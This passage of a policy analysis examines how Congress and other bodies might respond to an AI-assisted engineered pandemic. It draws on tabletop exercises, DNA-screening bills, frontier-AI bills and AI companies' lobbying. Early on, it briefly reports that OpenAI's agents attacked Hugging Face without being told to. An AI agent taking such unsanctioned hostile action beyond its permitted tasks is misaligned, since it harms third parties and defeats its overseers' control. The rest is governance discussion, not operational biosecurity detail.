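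### How a pandemic would differ

The break-in killed nobody, while a pandemic could kill millions. That difference mostly favours new rules. A senator would find it hard to hold one hearing and move on, and a president who had just signed a voluntary accord would have to explain why it had not been enough. But responding to the disease would leave the government less time for AI. AI companies could also argue for faster development by offering to help find a vaccine, which is a stronger argument than the cyber defence they could offer after the break-in.

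Uncertainty about the cause of an outbreak would make new AI rules harder to pass. After the break-in, legislators never had to argue over whether AI was responsible, but they still disagreed about China, liability and whether federal rules should override state laws. After an outbreak, they would have the same disagreements and would also argue about whether AI had played any part.

Advocates could also lose bipartisan support if it were unclear who was to blame. Hawley and Van Hollen were able to criticise OpenAI on the same day because the facts did not favour either party. If the blame might lie with a chatbot, a laboratory or a foreign government, each party could adopt its own explanation, as with the origin of COVID-19.

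OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone telling them to, which is the danger that people who want to halt frontier AI worry about most. But a terrorist who used a chatbot to plan an outbreak would be in control throughout, so an off switch for rogue AI would seem irrelevant.

If investigators can name a particular company's model within a few months, the extra deaths probably matter more than the extra doubt. The June controls suggest that the first response would be an order to withdraw the model until its maker fixed the fault. If investigators cannot name a model, the break-in is a discouraging precedent, because Congress had not acted by December even though it had a named culprit and a bill already drafted.

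## What leaders chose when shown an AI-engineered pandemic

The AI incidents of 2026 killed nobody, so they reveal little about how officials would react to mass death. In a tabletop exercise, organisers walk experts and officials through an invented disaster and ask what they would do. The participants are often people governments would turn to for advice after a real outbreak.

The most relevant exercise took place at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, ran it with the conference. Fourteen senior figures considered a fictional pandemic that extremists had engineered with biodesign tools, and then recommended controls. They wanted action soon but preferred targeted measures to broad ones.

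### Sixty million imaginary deaths

*Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* (Severance, O'Prey and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in three parts. On July 15, 2026, then 17 months away, doctors in several cities of an invented country are seeing an unusual virus. About 55,000 cases are known worldwide, and scientists notice signs of engineering. Four weeks later, the authorities know that an extremist group called KILL-9 released the virus, and evidence from its compound confirms that it used biodesign tools. A year after that, on August 14, 2027, more than 850 million people have caught the disease, 60 million have died, and vaccine distribution is only beginning.

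At that point the participants became members of an international commission of inquiry. They considered six measures and judged how well each would work, how feasible it was and how much it would hold back useful science. They could recommend adopting a measure, rejecting it or exploring it further.

| Option | What it means | What participants thought |
|---|---|---|
| Managed access | Users show that they are legitimate before they can use a tool, with stricter checks for riskier tools | The most promising option: fairly effective, feasible and unlikely to hold back science |
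| Incentives | Governments offer grants, tax breaks or faster approvals to those who take precautions | Liked, especially at the national level |
| Built-in screening | The tool checks its own designs and blocks or flags dangerous ones | Valuable, but the technology is immature |
| Codes of conduct | Scientists agree on voluntary standards | Easy to adopt, but may not stop a determined attacker |
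| Penalties | Governments prosecute or impose sanctions on those who misuse the tools | Sharply divided |
| Limits on training data | Only approved researchers can get certain data about pathogens | Mostly rejected |

Managed access appealed to the group partly because it could be a compromise with open science. Academics like to publish their tools so that anyone can use, check and maintain them, and participants thought a restricted service might offer the same benefits. They wanted researchers from every region to have a fair chance of access. Anthropic already does something similar with its most capable general-purpose model, keeping protein design out of general access, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026).

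It is less clear that managed access would have stopped KILL-9. The group had trained virologists and posed as a biotechnology start-up, so it might have passed a credential check. It could also have used an open-source tool, which has no such check.

The most concrete incentive participants suggested was for funders to make biosecurity precautions a condition of research grants. The American government later used similar funding conditions to restrict gain-of-function research, though such conditions have little influence on frontier AI companies.

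The group was more hopeful about what screening tools might do one day than about what they could already do. One participant said the tools "aren't very good".

The group's views on voluntary standards were a little inconsistent. Several participants warned that codes of conduct could become "security theater". But the group also strongly agreed that the scientific community should lead in setting norms, because developers understand their models better than regulators do. These views are compatible only if developers have a reason besides the codes to behave well. Participants pointed to the companies that sell synthetic DNA, many of which voluntarily screen orders. They noted that these companies could face lawsuits if an attacker used their products. So the self-governance they admired depends partly on the threat of legal liability.

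Penalties split the group because some valued them as a deterrent, while others doubted that countries would ever agree on how to enforce them.

The participants' rejection of limits on training data is weaker evidence than it looks, because they seem to have rejected a broader proposal than the one they were given. They objected that vast amounts of biological data were already in public databases. But the option, as Severance and colleagues define it, covered only data that were not yet public or that scientists had yet to produce, and they acknowledge that the group hardly discussed either.

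Expert opinion may also have shifted since then, so a similar group might well rank this option higher today. NTI reports that a growing number of leading experts want safeguards on high-risk biological data. Steph Guerra of RAND, a research organisation that often advises the American government, told Axios in August 2026 that legitimate scientists should be the ones who can access the datasets most open to misuse.

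### Action soon, but no new regime

None of the fourteen wanted to wait and see. They agreed that existing institutions were not ready, because the World Health Organization and the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, lacked the technical expertise and could not adapt quickly enough. Still, they had little interest in a new treaty or regulator and preferred to improve what already existed. The only new body they wanted was an official international forum where governments could discuss the risks.

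Participants warned that broad restrictions could miss the worst dangers while holding back useful research, and that hasty restrictions could make people feel safer than they were. They also thought ordinary regulation would be too slow to keep up with AI, and suggested borrowing methods from banking and cybersecurity.

Several of the group's ideas were about catching attackers, such as having governments monitor laboratory supply chains, digital communications and payments for signs of a weapons project. Such monitoring is more like the surveillance law that followed September 11 than a licence for AI models. The group came closest to limiting AI itself when it suggested that the forum could discuss "red lines", meaning levels of ability that should trigger immediate intervention. A red line could in principle lead to a pause, but the group proposed only discussing them.

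Severance and colleagues added four recommendations of their own, which they say the participants do not necessarily share:

- Governments, companies and charities should fund research on safeguards.
- Governments should set up AI safety and security institutes whose work includes biology.
- Countries should develop and share good practice through a global platform.
- Scientists and security agencies should use AI to detect outbreaks and develop vaccines.

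These recommendations are milder than the participants' own choices in at least one way. The participants thought managed access was feasible, while Severance and colleagues list it as a topic for research. They also suggest that independent testing of safeguards could reduce the need for "restrictive regulations". NTI has a stake in the third recommendation because one of the platforms that would be supported is NTI's own forum.

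So after 60 million imaginary deaths, neither the participants nor the organisers asked for a licensing system or a pause.

### Why the exercise is weak evidence about frontier AI

All six options were about biological models or data. Nobody asked the group whether to license or pause frontier AI, so its silence on those measures doesn't show that it rejected them. The participants could have raised the subject themselves, since their task covered the misuse of AI in biology generally, and Severance and colleagues don't mention anyone doing so. But people with six options to cover in one session will mostly discuss those six.

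The story also gave them no reason to think about frontier AI, because KILL-9 used specialised tools and no chatbot played a part in the attack. An exercise about a chatbot-assisted outbreak might have gone very differently.

The script left out most of the politics, besides settling attribution in advance. The authorities identified KILL-9 when fewer than 10,000 people had died, and the story then skips the following year, when nearly all of the 60 million deaths occurred. In a real pandemic, legislators would spend that year arguing about whom to punish, with bereaved families watching. The participants came in afterwards as experts on a commission, with no voters to answer to.

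The fourteen participants were also not typical of the people who would make the decision. Two, including the chief executive, worked for Twist Bioscience, which sells synthetic DNA, and a third led work on AI at the consultancy Accenture. These three may have made the group more sympathetic to self-governance. Nobody came from a company that builds frontier models. Going by their listed jobs, none was an elected politician, and only the director of the German military's microbiology institute was clearly a serving official. But people who agree to spend time considering an engineered pandemic probably worry about the risk more than most legislators do, which should have made them keener on strict rules.

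More importantly, we can't tell whether the story changed anyone's mind. Severance and colleagues give no ratings from before it began, and the same people might have chosen managed access without hearing it. NTI designed the exercise and has long championed managed access, so it's not very surprising that this option came first. A better test would be to run the exercise with several groups, add licensing to the list for half of them, and record everyone's views beforehand.

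### An earlier simulation, with the vaccine first

A year earlier, 24 senior leaders had taken part in an exercise with a similar scenario, held alongside the same conference. FP Analytics, a research group that belongs to the publisher of *Foreign Policy* magazine, organised it with CEPI, a coalition that finances vaccines against epidemic diseases. FP Analytics' *Fighting 'Smart' Pandemics* (2024) describes the exercise. Participants played governments, international bodies and two invented coalitions, one of drug companies and one of AI companies.

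In this version, a new disease kills a fifth of the people it infects. AI speeds up vaccine design, and the worst is over by July 2026. An anarchist group claims responsibility only after that, and intelligence agencies find that the group used AI to design the virus.

That order of events helped AI's reputation, because AI had helped end the pandemic before anyone knew it had helped start it. Earlier in the scenario, social media campaigns had claimed that AI was dangerous and could not be trusted. The teams playing the WHO and the AI coalition responded by jointly reassuring people that AI-enabled vaccines were safe. By the time AI's role in creating the virus came out, the health authorities had already publicly vouched for the technology. This could easily happen in a real pandemic. Officials who need people to accept an AI-designed vaccine have a good reason to play down other dangers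 from AI, and they may treat an honest campaign for AI rules as part of the same misinformation.

Once the attack came to light, the American and European teams called for tighter laboratory security and a coordinated effort to detect weapons work. The WHO team wanted regulation that would prevent the next attack instead of just responding to the last one. The team playing the African health agency complained that its region was suffering from a virus even though it had produced neither the virus nor the technology used to make it.

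The AI coalition's team argued that the industry had a duty to regulate itself because it understood the technology best, and that punitive rules could stifle life-saving innovation. This was role play, so it shows only what the participants expected AI companies to say. The voluntary accord that AI companies signed with the White House in September 2026 suggests that they guessed well.

When the participants stepped out of their roles, they called screening DNA orders urgent and essential, reasoning that a digital design cannot infect anyone until somebody makes it. FP Analytics also calls for stronger governance of generative AI but proposes no particular limit on it.

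### The exercises of 2026

RAND has since run a much larger set of ten exercises, with 119 participants who included senior government officials (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, *Infinite Potential*, 2026). In the scenario, somebody accidentally releases an AI-generated virus and causes a pandemic, while several states and other groups race to get similar weapons.

The participants disagreed about whether it was more useful to restrict AI models or to concentrate on the particular people and states that might misuse them, and their recommendations depended heavily on which side they took. They also disagreed about whether AI made existing biological threats somewhat worse or changed them completely. Someone who believes AI changes these threats completely has a much stronger reason to restrict the models. These exercises came closer than any others on AI and pandemics to addressing frontier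 AI, but they produced no settled answer.

The participants did agree that their most urgent need was better surveillance and early warning of outbreaks. The setting may have encouraged this. In *Infinite Potential*, an earlier report from the same series, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues explain that participants act as a committee of the US National Security Council. People in that role naturally think about enemies and warning systems before they think about licensing an industry.

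The remedies also seem to depend on what causes the disaster in the scenario. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* covers exercises in which the danger came from a powerful AI model and the harm was to computer systems. The proposals in those exercises did include restricting access to the model. Officials also had to rely on the developer's risk assessment because they had no trustworthy way to make their own. An exercise that combined this kind of model with a pandemic would be more informative about frontier AI than the Munich ones.

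### What the groups had in common

In the three pandemic stories, DNA screening did best in 2024, managed access in 2025 and surveillance in 2026. None of these would stop a company from building a more capable general-purpose model. Each group also worried about losing the benefits of the technology that had caused the pandemic in its story.

The Munich scripts encouraged that worry, because AI speeds up the vaccine in both. In the 2025 script, though, the help is surprisingly modest. The vaccine arrives 13 months after the outbreak begins, slightly later than the first COVID-19 vaccines did, and the underlying model assumes four million doses a day. At that rate, giving everyone in the world a single dose would take more than five years. The participants still emphasised AI's value for making vaccines, so the argument that AI is the cure can persuade experts even when the vaccine comes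 late.

The groups' agreement is less impressive because they were not fully independent. The Munich conference was a partner in two of the exercises. CEPI supported the 2024 simulation, and CEPI's chair and a RAND scientist were among the fourteen participants in 2025. These people know one another's ideas. Their agreement is fairly good evidence that biosecurity specialists would recommend narrow rules after an outbreak, but much weaker evidence of what a frightened Congress would pass.

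AI companies apparently expect a rougher response from Congress. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies have been privately rehearsing the political reaction to an AI catastrophe, though they think a cyberattack is the most likely cause. Their planners assume that Democrats would quickly try to shut down AI, but expect them to struggle because many legislators don't understand the technology, the economy depends on data centre construction, and anyone can already download capable models. OpenAI confirmed that it runs such exercises but said it does not treat the scenarios as inevitable.

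The companies and the Munich group may both be right, because the companies were predicting what politicians would try to do, while the Munich group was deciding what politicians ought to do. According to Curi, executives believe no regulation can pass now, but they are hurrying to educate members of Congress so that they can shape the bills leaders consider after the first catastrophe. If they succeed, Congress could have to choose, much as the fourteen people in Munich did, from a list that does not include a pause.

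## Which rules are ready to pass

Congress took several of the Patriot Act's powers from proposals it had rejected in the 1990s. After an engineered pandemic in 2027, it would probably start with existing drafts again. The most complete of these concern synthetic DNA. Most bills to control frontier AI lack bipartisan support, industry backing or an agency that could administer them.

Every pending bill, including the AI Kill Switch Act, lapses in early January 2027. Sponsors can reintroduce the same text at once, but a bill that has already passed one chamber has to start again.

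### Synthetic DNA

The United States now has a binding rule on synthesis screening, but it covers only people who take federal money. The White House issued it on November 5, 2026, fifteen months after its own deadline, and it takes full effect in October 2027. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, researchers with federal life sciences funding will have to use certified suppliers when they buy synthetic DNA and RNA or benchtop synthesisers (machines that make DNA in the buyer's laboratory). A certified supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code), verify its customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. One researcher's violation can count against an entire institution, and the penalty can be up to five years without federal funding.

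The policy doesn't cover people without federal funding. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that 25% of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. A terrorist is also unlikely to have federal funding. Suppliers that serve both federally funded and private customers may choose to screen everyone, but those with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening.

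The policy also depends on the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has to write the standards and test the screening software. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*, reports that Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford University, said NIST had a lot to do in a short time and might not get the money. A later president could revise the policy without Congress's approval.

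A Senate bill, U.S. Congress' *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), would extend screening to the whole American market. Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, introduced it in January 2026. It would direct the Commerce Department to require screening by anyone who sells synthetic DNA, or equipment for making it, to people in the United States. The department would audit suppliers and test their defences at random intervals. A company that broke the rules could owe up to $750,000. Universities with good records could get faster checks, and clearly harmless products could be exempt from customer checks.

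A bipartisan House bill on the same subject, H.R. 10197, followed on August 31 and is in committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197* (2026). NTI wants Congress to merge the two bills and pass the result early in 2027. President Trump should find the merged bill hard to veto because his own 2025 order on biological research calls for such a law, as a witness told a House hearing that December (House Energy and Commerce Committee's *O&I Subcommittee Holds Hearing on AI and Biotechnology* (2025)).

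Even if Congress passed the Senate bill two months into a pandemic, suppliers might not have to comply until more than a year after the outbreak began, because the bill gives the Commerce Department a year to write the rules.

The screening bill that has advanced furthest would do much less. The Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act would give NIST $5 million a year to develop standards. The House took it up on July 20, according to the Congressional Record's *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* (2026), and BillTrack50 shows that the Senate received it the next day. The House Science Committee praises the bill in *The Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* for strengthening biosecurity "without regulation".

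A finished bill can also sit unused for years. Scientists built poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002, and *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes what followed as a progression of "reactive steps". The government's first guidance, in 2010, was voluntary. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) counts 18 federal actions on screening since 2022, compared with three between 2006 and 2018. The 18 include reports, letters and bills, but no act of Congress. Representative Anna Eshoo introduced a bill to regulate DNA suppliers in July 2023, after COVID-19 had killed more than a million Americans. According to Sherwood-Randall and colleagues, it never reached the stage where a committee amends and votes on a bill.

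Europe may get a general law first. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make every seller of synthetic DNA in the EU screen its orders, with fines of up to 5% of worldwide revenue. Mehta and Hopkins say adoption is expected in 2027. Britain published guidance in 2024 but does not enforce it, and a New Zealand bill has stalled over a dispute about genetically modified organisms. China has no national rule, though some of its largest suppliers say they screen.

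An American law would affect many of these countries anyway, because American buyers account for 30–40% of the world's purchases and foreign suppliers would have to comply to keep selling to them. Mehta and Hopkins think such a law could reduce the risk from about half of all orders. So far, only a small fraction of the more than 700 known suppliers have publicly identifiable screening, according to *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026). The charitable funder Sentinel Bio has an optimistic target of getting more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, according to *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026).

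### Biodesign tools and biological data

Managed access to biodesign tools was the favourite option in the 2025 Munich exercise, but Congress has no comparable bill ready. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues list dozens of recent bills on biosecurity and AI, and none would restrict who can use these tools. The closest is the Cloud LAB Act, which would require identity checks for people who run experiments in automated laboratories over the internet.

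The bills on biological data are mostly meant to make it easier to use. The bipartisan Web of Biological Data Act would create a single portal where American researchers could find high-quality data. The aim is to train better models and stay ahead of China, according to NSCEB (2026), a biotechnology commission that advises Congress. Another bill would have NIST set standards that make biological datasets easier for AI models to read.

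A portal could later be used to restrict access, though. If researchers already had to log in to one government site, an official could add a stricter check for the most dangerous data without building a new system. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues recommend a federal office to oversee biological data, with access that depends on how sensitive the data are. The RAND plan that Axios described in August also includes tiers of access, as one of nine measures against an AI-assisted attack. Drug companies already keep much of their data private, so tiered access would mainly affect universities, whose scientists publish openly and would lose some of the benefit of one another's work.

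Lawmakers would still have to turn these recommendations into law. If investigators found that a biodesign tool had helped to create a pandemic, Congress would have to decide which tools to restrict, who counts as a legitimate scientist and what to do about copies people had already downloaded. It could easily pass a DNA screening law while it debated those questions.

### Frontier AI

The most drastic American proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argued in November that the bill would criminalise AI that already exists.

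Casar has since said that a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI), is a priority for the next Congress. That ban might attract more votes, but a pandemic would be an odd argument for it, because a chatbot doesn't need to improve itself to answer a terrorist's questions.

A testing law has better prospects. Republican senators Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn and Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal sponsored the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would have the Energy Department test frontier models before release, including for whether they help with biological weapons. By August 2026 the bill had not got past its first committee. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues list AI bills from the last two Congresses, and only two of those had reached a floor vote. Both were about intimate images shared or faked without consent.

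California's legislature passed a more detailed bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, test each model before release and be able to shut it down. If a model contributed to mass casualties and its developer had skipped the tests, the developer would have been presumed at fault unless it could prove otherwise.

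Sherwood-Randall and colleagues say these liability rules are among the most fully developed available. They suggest adding a right for private individuals to sue, which bereaved families would probably demand after a pandemic. They also describe a stricter option that treats an AI model like a wild animal, whose keeper must pay for the harm it does no matter how careful the keeper was.

Anthropic has drafted its own bill, which Politico published on October 16. According to The Next Web, the draft would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic called the wording of that provision "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

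The need to prove imminent danger matters a lot for biology because, before an outbreak, officials would have to convince a judge that a model was about to help cause one, using the sort of evidence that experts already dispute. Convincing a judge would be much easier after people had died in an attack that the model had helped with.

The European Union could act without passing a new law. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself, restrict their sale, and fine their makers. It could act against a model while Congress was still holding hearings. But its order would apply only in Europe, and the company could keep training a more capable model elsewhere.

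### What the AI companies support

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed the June 2026 letter to Congress on DNA screening. Two think tanks, the Institute for Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), organised it, according to GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). The full text, FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), asks Congress to require suppliers to check orders and customers and to keep records that would help investigators trace a threat to its source. It concedes that the evidence on AI's present danger is "genuinely mixed" but says the trend is hard to dispute.

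The heads of Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies also signed the letter, although their firms make synthetic DNA and would have to obey the law. So did Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist known for scepticism about grand claims for AI. They could all sign because, in the letter's words, "Support for screening does not depend on any particular view of AI." Support for a bill on frontier AI is harder to separate from such views. Three weeks after the letter, Senator Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, quoted it when he wrote to the White House about AI and synthetic DNA (Senator Ossoff's office (2026)).

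In September OpenAI went further and asked to be regulated itself. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for mandatory national safety requirements based on a model's capabilities, and promised to support state laws until Congress acts. The company also backed four California bills, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*. Two concern independent safety assessments and the auditors who conduct them. A third would protect children who use companion chatbots, and the fourth would require AI models to follow federal screening standards meant to prevent AI-enabled biological threats.

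How much these positions matter depends on the details. Screening costs AI companies almost nothing. "Mandatory" rules on their own models could mean anything from publishing a safety plan to waiting for a licence. Anthropic's draft shows that a company can want a binding law and still want it to be hard for the government to block a model. But having publicly asked for mandatory rules, OpenAI will find it harder to argue after a disaster that there should be none.

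### How the proposals compare

| Proposal | Finished text | Sponsors | Industry support | Agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA screening for everyone | Yes, in both chambers | Both parties | Strong, from DNA and AI companies | Commerce Department and NIST, which need money |
| Managed access to biodesign tools | No | None yet | Some companies restrict their own tools | None chosen |
| Federal testing of frontier models | Yes | Both parties | OpenAI wants mandatory rules of some kind | Energy Department |
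| Anthropic's draft | Partly, with changes promised | None announced | Anthropic | Courts would decide whether to block a model |
| Ban on superintelligence | Yes | An independent and a Democrat | None from the leading companies | A new department |
| EU AI Act | Already law | Not needed | Not needed | European Commission |

DNA screening is by far the most ready to pass. A frightened Congress could pass it within weeks. Twist Bioscience, Ginkgo Bioworks and Integrated DNA Technologies, three large firms in the business, have endorsed the Senate bill, according to Senator Cotton's office, so there would be little lobbying against it. Members who voted for it could truthfully say that it would make the next attack harder, and many might then feel they had done enough.

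A pandemic would be more likely to lead to AI rules if Congress had already passed the DNA screening bill. If the bill passed in early 2027 and somebody still caused a pandemic in 2029, the easiest remedy would already have failed. Some legislators would want to tighten screening, but others would turn to the next proposal, which would probably be mandatory testing of AI models. People who want strict rules on frontier AI therefore have a self-interested reason to help pass the bill now, in addition to its own merits.

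Wider rules could also pass as additions to a narrow bill. The California bill on biological threats already ties AI models to the federal screening standards. During an emergency, a senator could add a similar clause to a DNA bill, and then add a duty to test models for biological abilities. This would be much less strict than requiring a licence, but it would give an agency some authority over frontier models, which a later Congress could extend.

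An AI law would be more likely to pass if the outbreak exposed a failure that DNA screening couldn't have fixed. If the attackers had bought nothing suspicious and a named chatbot had guided them throughout, a law on DNA suppliers would seem irrelevant. Hawley, Blackburn and Blumenthal would then have a finished bill and a good reason to push it. A ban on superintelligence would need further justification, because a testing law would address the same problem at a much lower cost.

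### Does preparation decide the outcome?

The Option Space argues that it largely does. Its study asks why some warning shots led to international agreements and others did not. It covers Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the ozone hole and COVID-19, and finds that agreement is more likely under five conditions:

- A trusted institution already has the expertise to bring countries together and draft a treaty.
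- Nobody can seriously doubt what caused the harm.
- The harm crosses borders.
- Governments' interests are aligned closely enough to overcome their rivalries.
- A technical or legal remedy is ready to use.

The ozone hole met all five conditions. Three Mile Island harmed only one country, and during COVID-19 governments disagreed about the cause and the vaccines.

Crossing borders is the only condition an engineered pandemic would be sure to meet. A treaty on DNA screening might do fairly well on the others. It would need proof that somebody engineered the pathogen, but not that AI helped. The technical remedy exists, and American and Chinese suppliers already belong to the same industry group, which sets common standards. A treaty on frontier AI would need proof of AI's role, an institution that does not exist, and cooperation between the United States and China on a technology that each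 fears the other will master first.

The five conditions are sensible, but the evidence for them is thin, and The Option Space calls its findings "a rough map of what might matter". It chose well-known cases that often come up in debates about AI. With five conditions and only a handful of cases, it is easy to find a condition that explains each failure. The conditions were also drawn from these cases, so the same cases can't be used to test them. Some of the conditions overlap as well.

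Preparation is not enough by itself, since the Eshoo bill was ready in 2023 and did not become law. It also doesn't always require a finished draft. The Chernobyl conventions were completed quickly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had people who could write them. For frontier AI, a permanent team of officials who understand the models might be more useful than another bill, because a bill drafted in 2026 could be out of date by the time anyone needed it.

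### Rules written in a panic

Some people fear the opposite problem, that a disaster would produce too much law. In 2024 the Washington think tank ITIF, which generally opposes strict technology rules, cited the first scare about AI and bioweapons as a warning. Its *The Shift in Rhetoric on AI and Biothreats Is a Lesson* recounts that experts said in 2023 chatbots could make bioterrorism far easier. Some legislators called for a federal agency with broad powers over AI developers, and some experts wanted to ban open-source language models. Then RAND reported that the models of the time did not increase the risk of an attack, and OpenAI found that GPT-4 gave at most mild help. ITIF concluded that a ban would have stifled innovation without making anyone safer.

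ITIF's reassurance was probably right about the models of 2023, but it stopped being right in April 2025, when OpenAI's o3 matched expert virologists. A government that treated ITIF's article as settled would have relaxed about a year too early. ITIF's policy recommendation has held up much better. It called for biosecurity rules that apply whatever technology an attacker uses, and the DNA screening that Altman and Amodei now support fits that description.

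In 2025, CNAS drew a different lesson from the history of nuclear power. It cites a statistical analysis that associated Three Mile Island with a 72% decline in reactor construction worldwide, and says that countries were more than 90% less likely to build nuclear plants after Chernobyl. The American industry was already in trouble before 1979, so some of the decline had other causes. But CNAS blames the reaction to the accidents for leaving countries short of clean power and Germany more dependent on fossil fuels. It wanted the government to manage AI's largest risks early so that a disaster would not provoke a similar reaction.

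Legislators could panic after a pandemic and pass a bad law, though people who would lose money from *any* rule have a reason to exaggerate this danger. Such a law might stop hospitals from using AI to study the disease, ban public research on safeguards, or do nothing useful while persuading voters that the problem was solved. Legislators are more likely to make these mistakes if they have to invent the rules during the emergency, so people who fear either overreaction or inaction can want to debate the rules beforehand.

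### Laws that wait for a disaster

Legislators could settle the argument early by passing a law that takes effect only if a stated event occurs. For example, Congress could decide in 2027 that developers will need a licence to release a frontier model once investigators find that AI helped cause an outbreak with more than 10,000 deaths. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues propose a fund for detecting outbreaks that would similarly release extra money automatically in an emergency. The AI Kill Switch Act also works partly this way, since an official could order a shutdown only after certain kinds of harm or misbehaviour.

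A conditional law is attractive because people who disagree about the danger can still agree on it. Suppose that licensing would cost the industry $10 billion a year. A company that puts the chance of an AI-assisted outbreak at 0.3% a year would expect the law to cost the industry only $30 million in the first year. Somebody who puts the chance at 5% would think the law well worth having. A company that fought the law hard would also have to explain why it was so worried about an event it had called very unlikely.

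It is hard to choose which event should trigger the law. In the worked example on attribution, which uses invented figures, investigators would have a 70% chance of proving that the pathogen was engineered, but only about an 8% chance of proving AI's role as well. A law that required proof of AI's role would therefore usually not take effect, even after an outbreak that AI had helped to cause. A law that required only proof of engineering would usually take effect, but it would sometimes punish AI companies for an attack they had no part in.

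Somebody also has to declare that the event has happened, and that person may have reasons not to. Under Congress's 2002 terrorism insurance law, the government shares insurers' losses only if the Treasury certifies an act of terrorism. The Treasury never certified the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013. Little insurance money depended on that decision, whereas a finding that AI had helped to cause a pandemic could cost some of the world's most valuable companies a lot of money. Those companies would lobby the official responsible for the finding, and they would have less reason to search their own records for evidence of AI's role.

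Congress can also weaken a law after passing it. In 2011 it passed automatic spending cuts that would start if its members failed to agree on a budget plan. They failed, the cuts began in 2013, and Congress voted to soften them before the end of that year. It could do the same to a licensing law, especially if AI companies were helping to make the vaccine. But the law would stay in force unless both chambers voted to change it, and few members would want to be seen casting that vote during a pandemic.

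The biggest limitation is that such a law takes effect only after people have died. It may encourage AI companies to watch one another, since one firm's carelessness would bring licensing for them all, but it would not make anyone screen a DNA order or test a model today. It could even become an excuse for putting off rules that would have prevented the outbreak. And a licensing agency that had not yet been set up would have no staff when it was needed.

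A less demanding law would reduce these problems. Congress could impose modest, temporary duties that take effect after an event that is easy to establish, such as an official finding that a pathogen was probably engineered. AI companies would then have to preserve their chat records, let investigators search them under a court's supervision, and test their newest models for biological abilities before releasing them. The order would not recover chats the companies had already deleted. But it would place little burden on an innocent company, and it would improve the odds of finding out whether AI had been involved, which any stricter law would depend on knowing.
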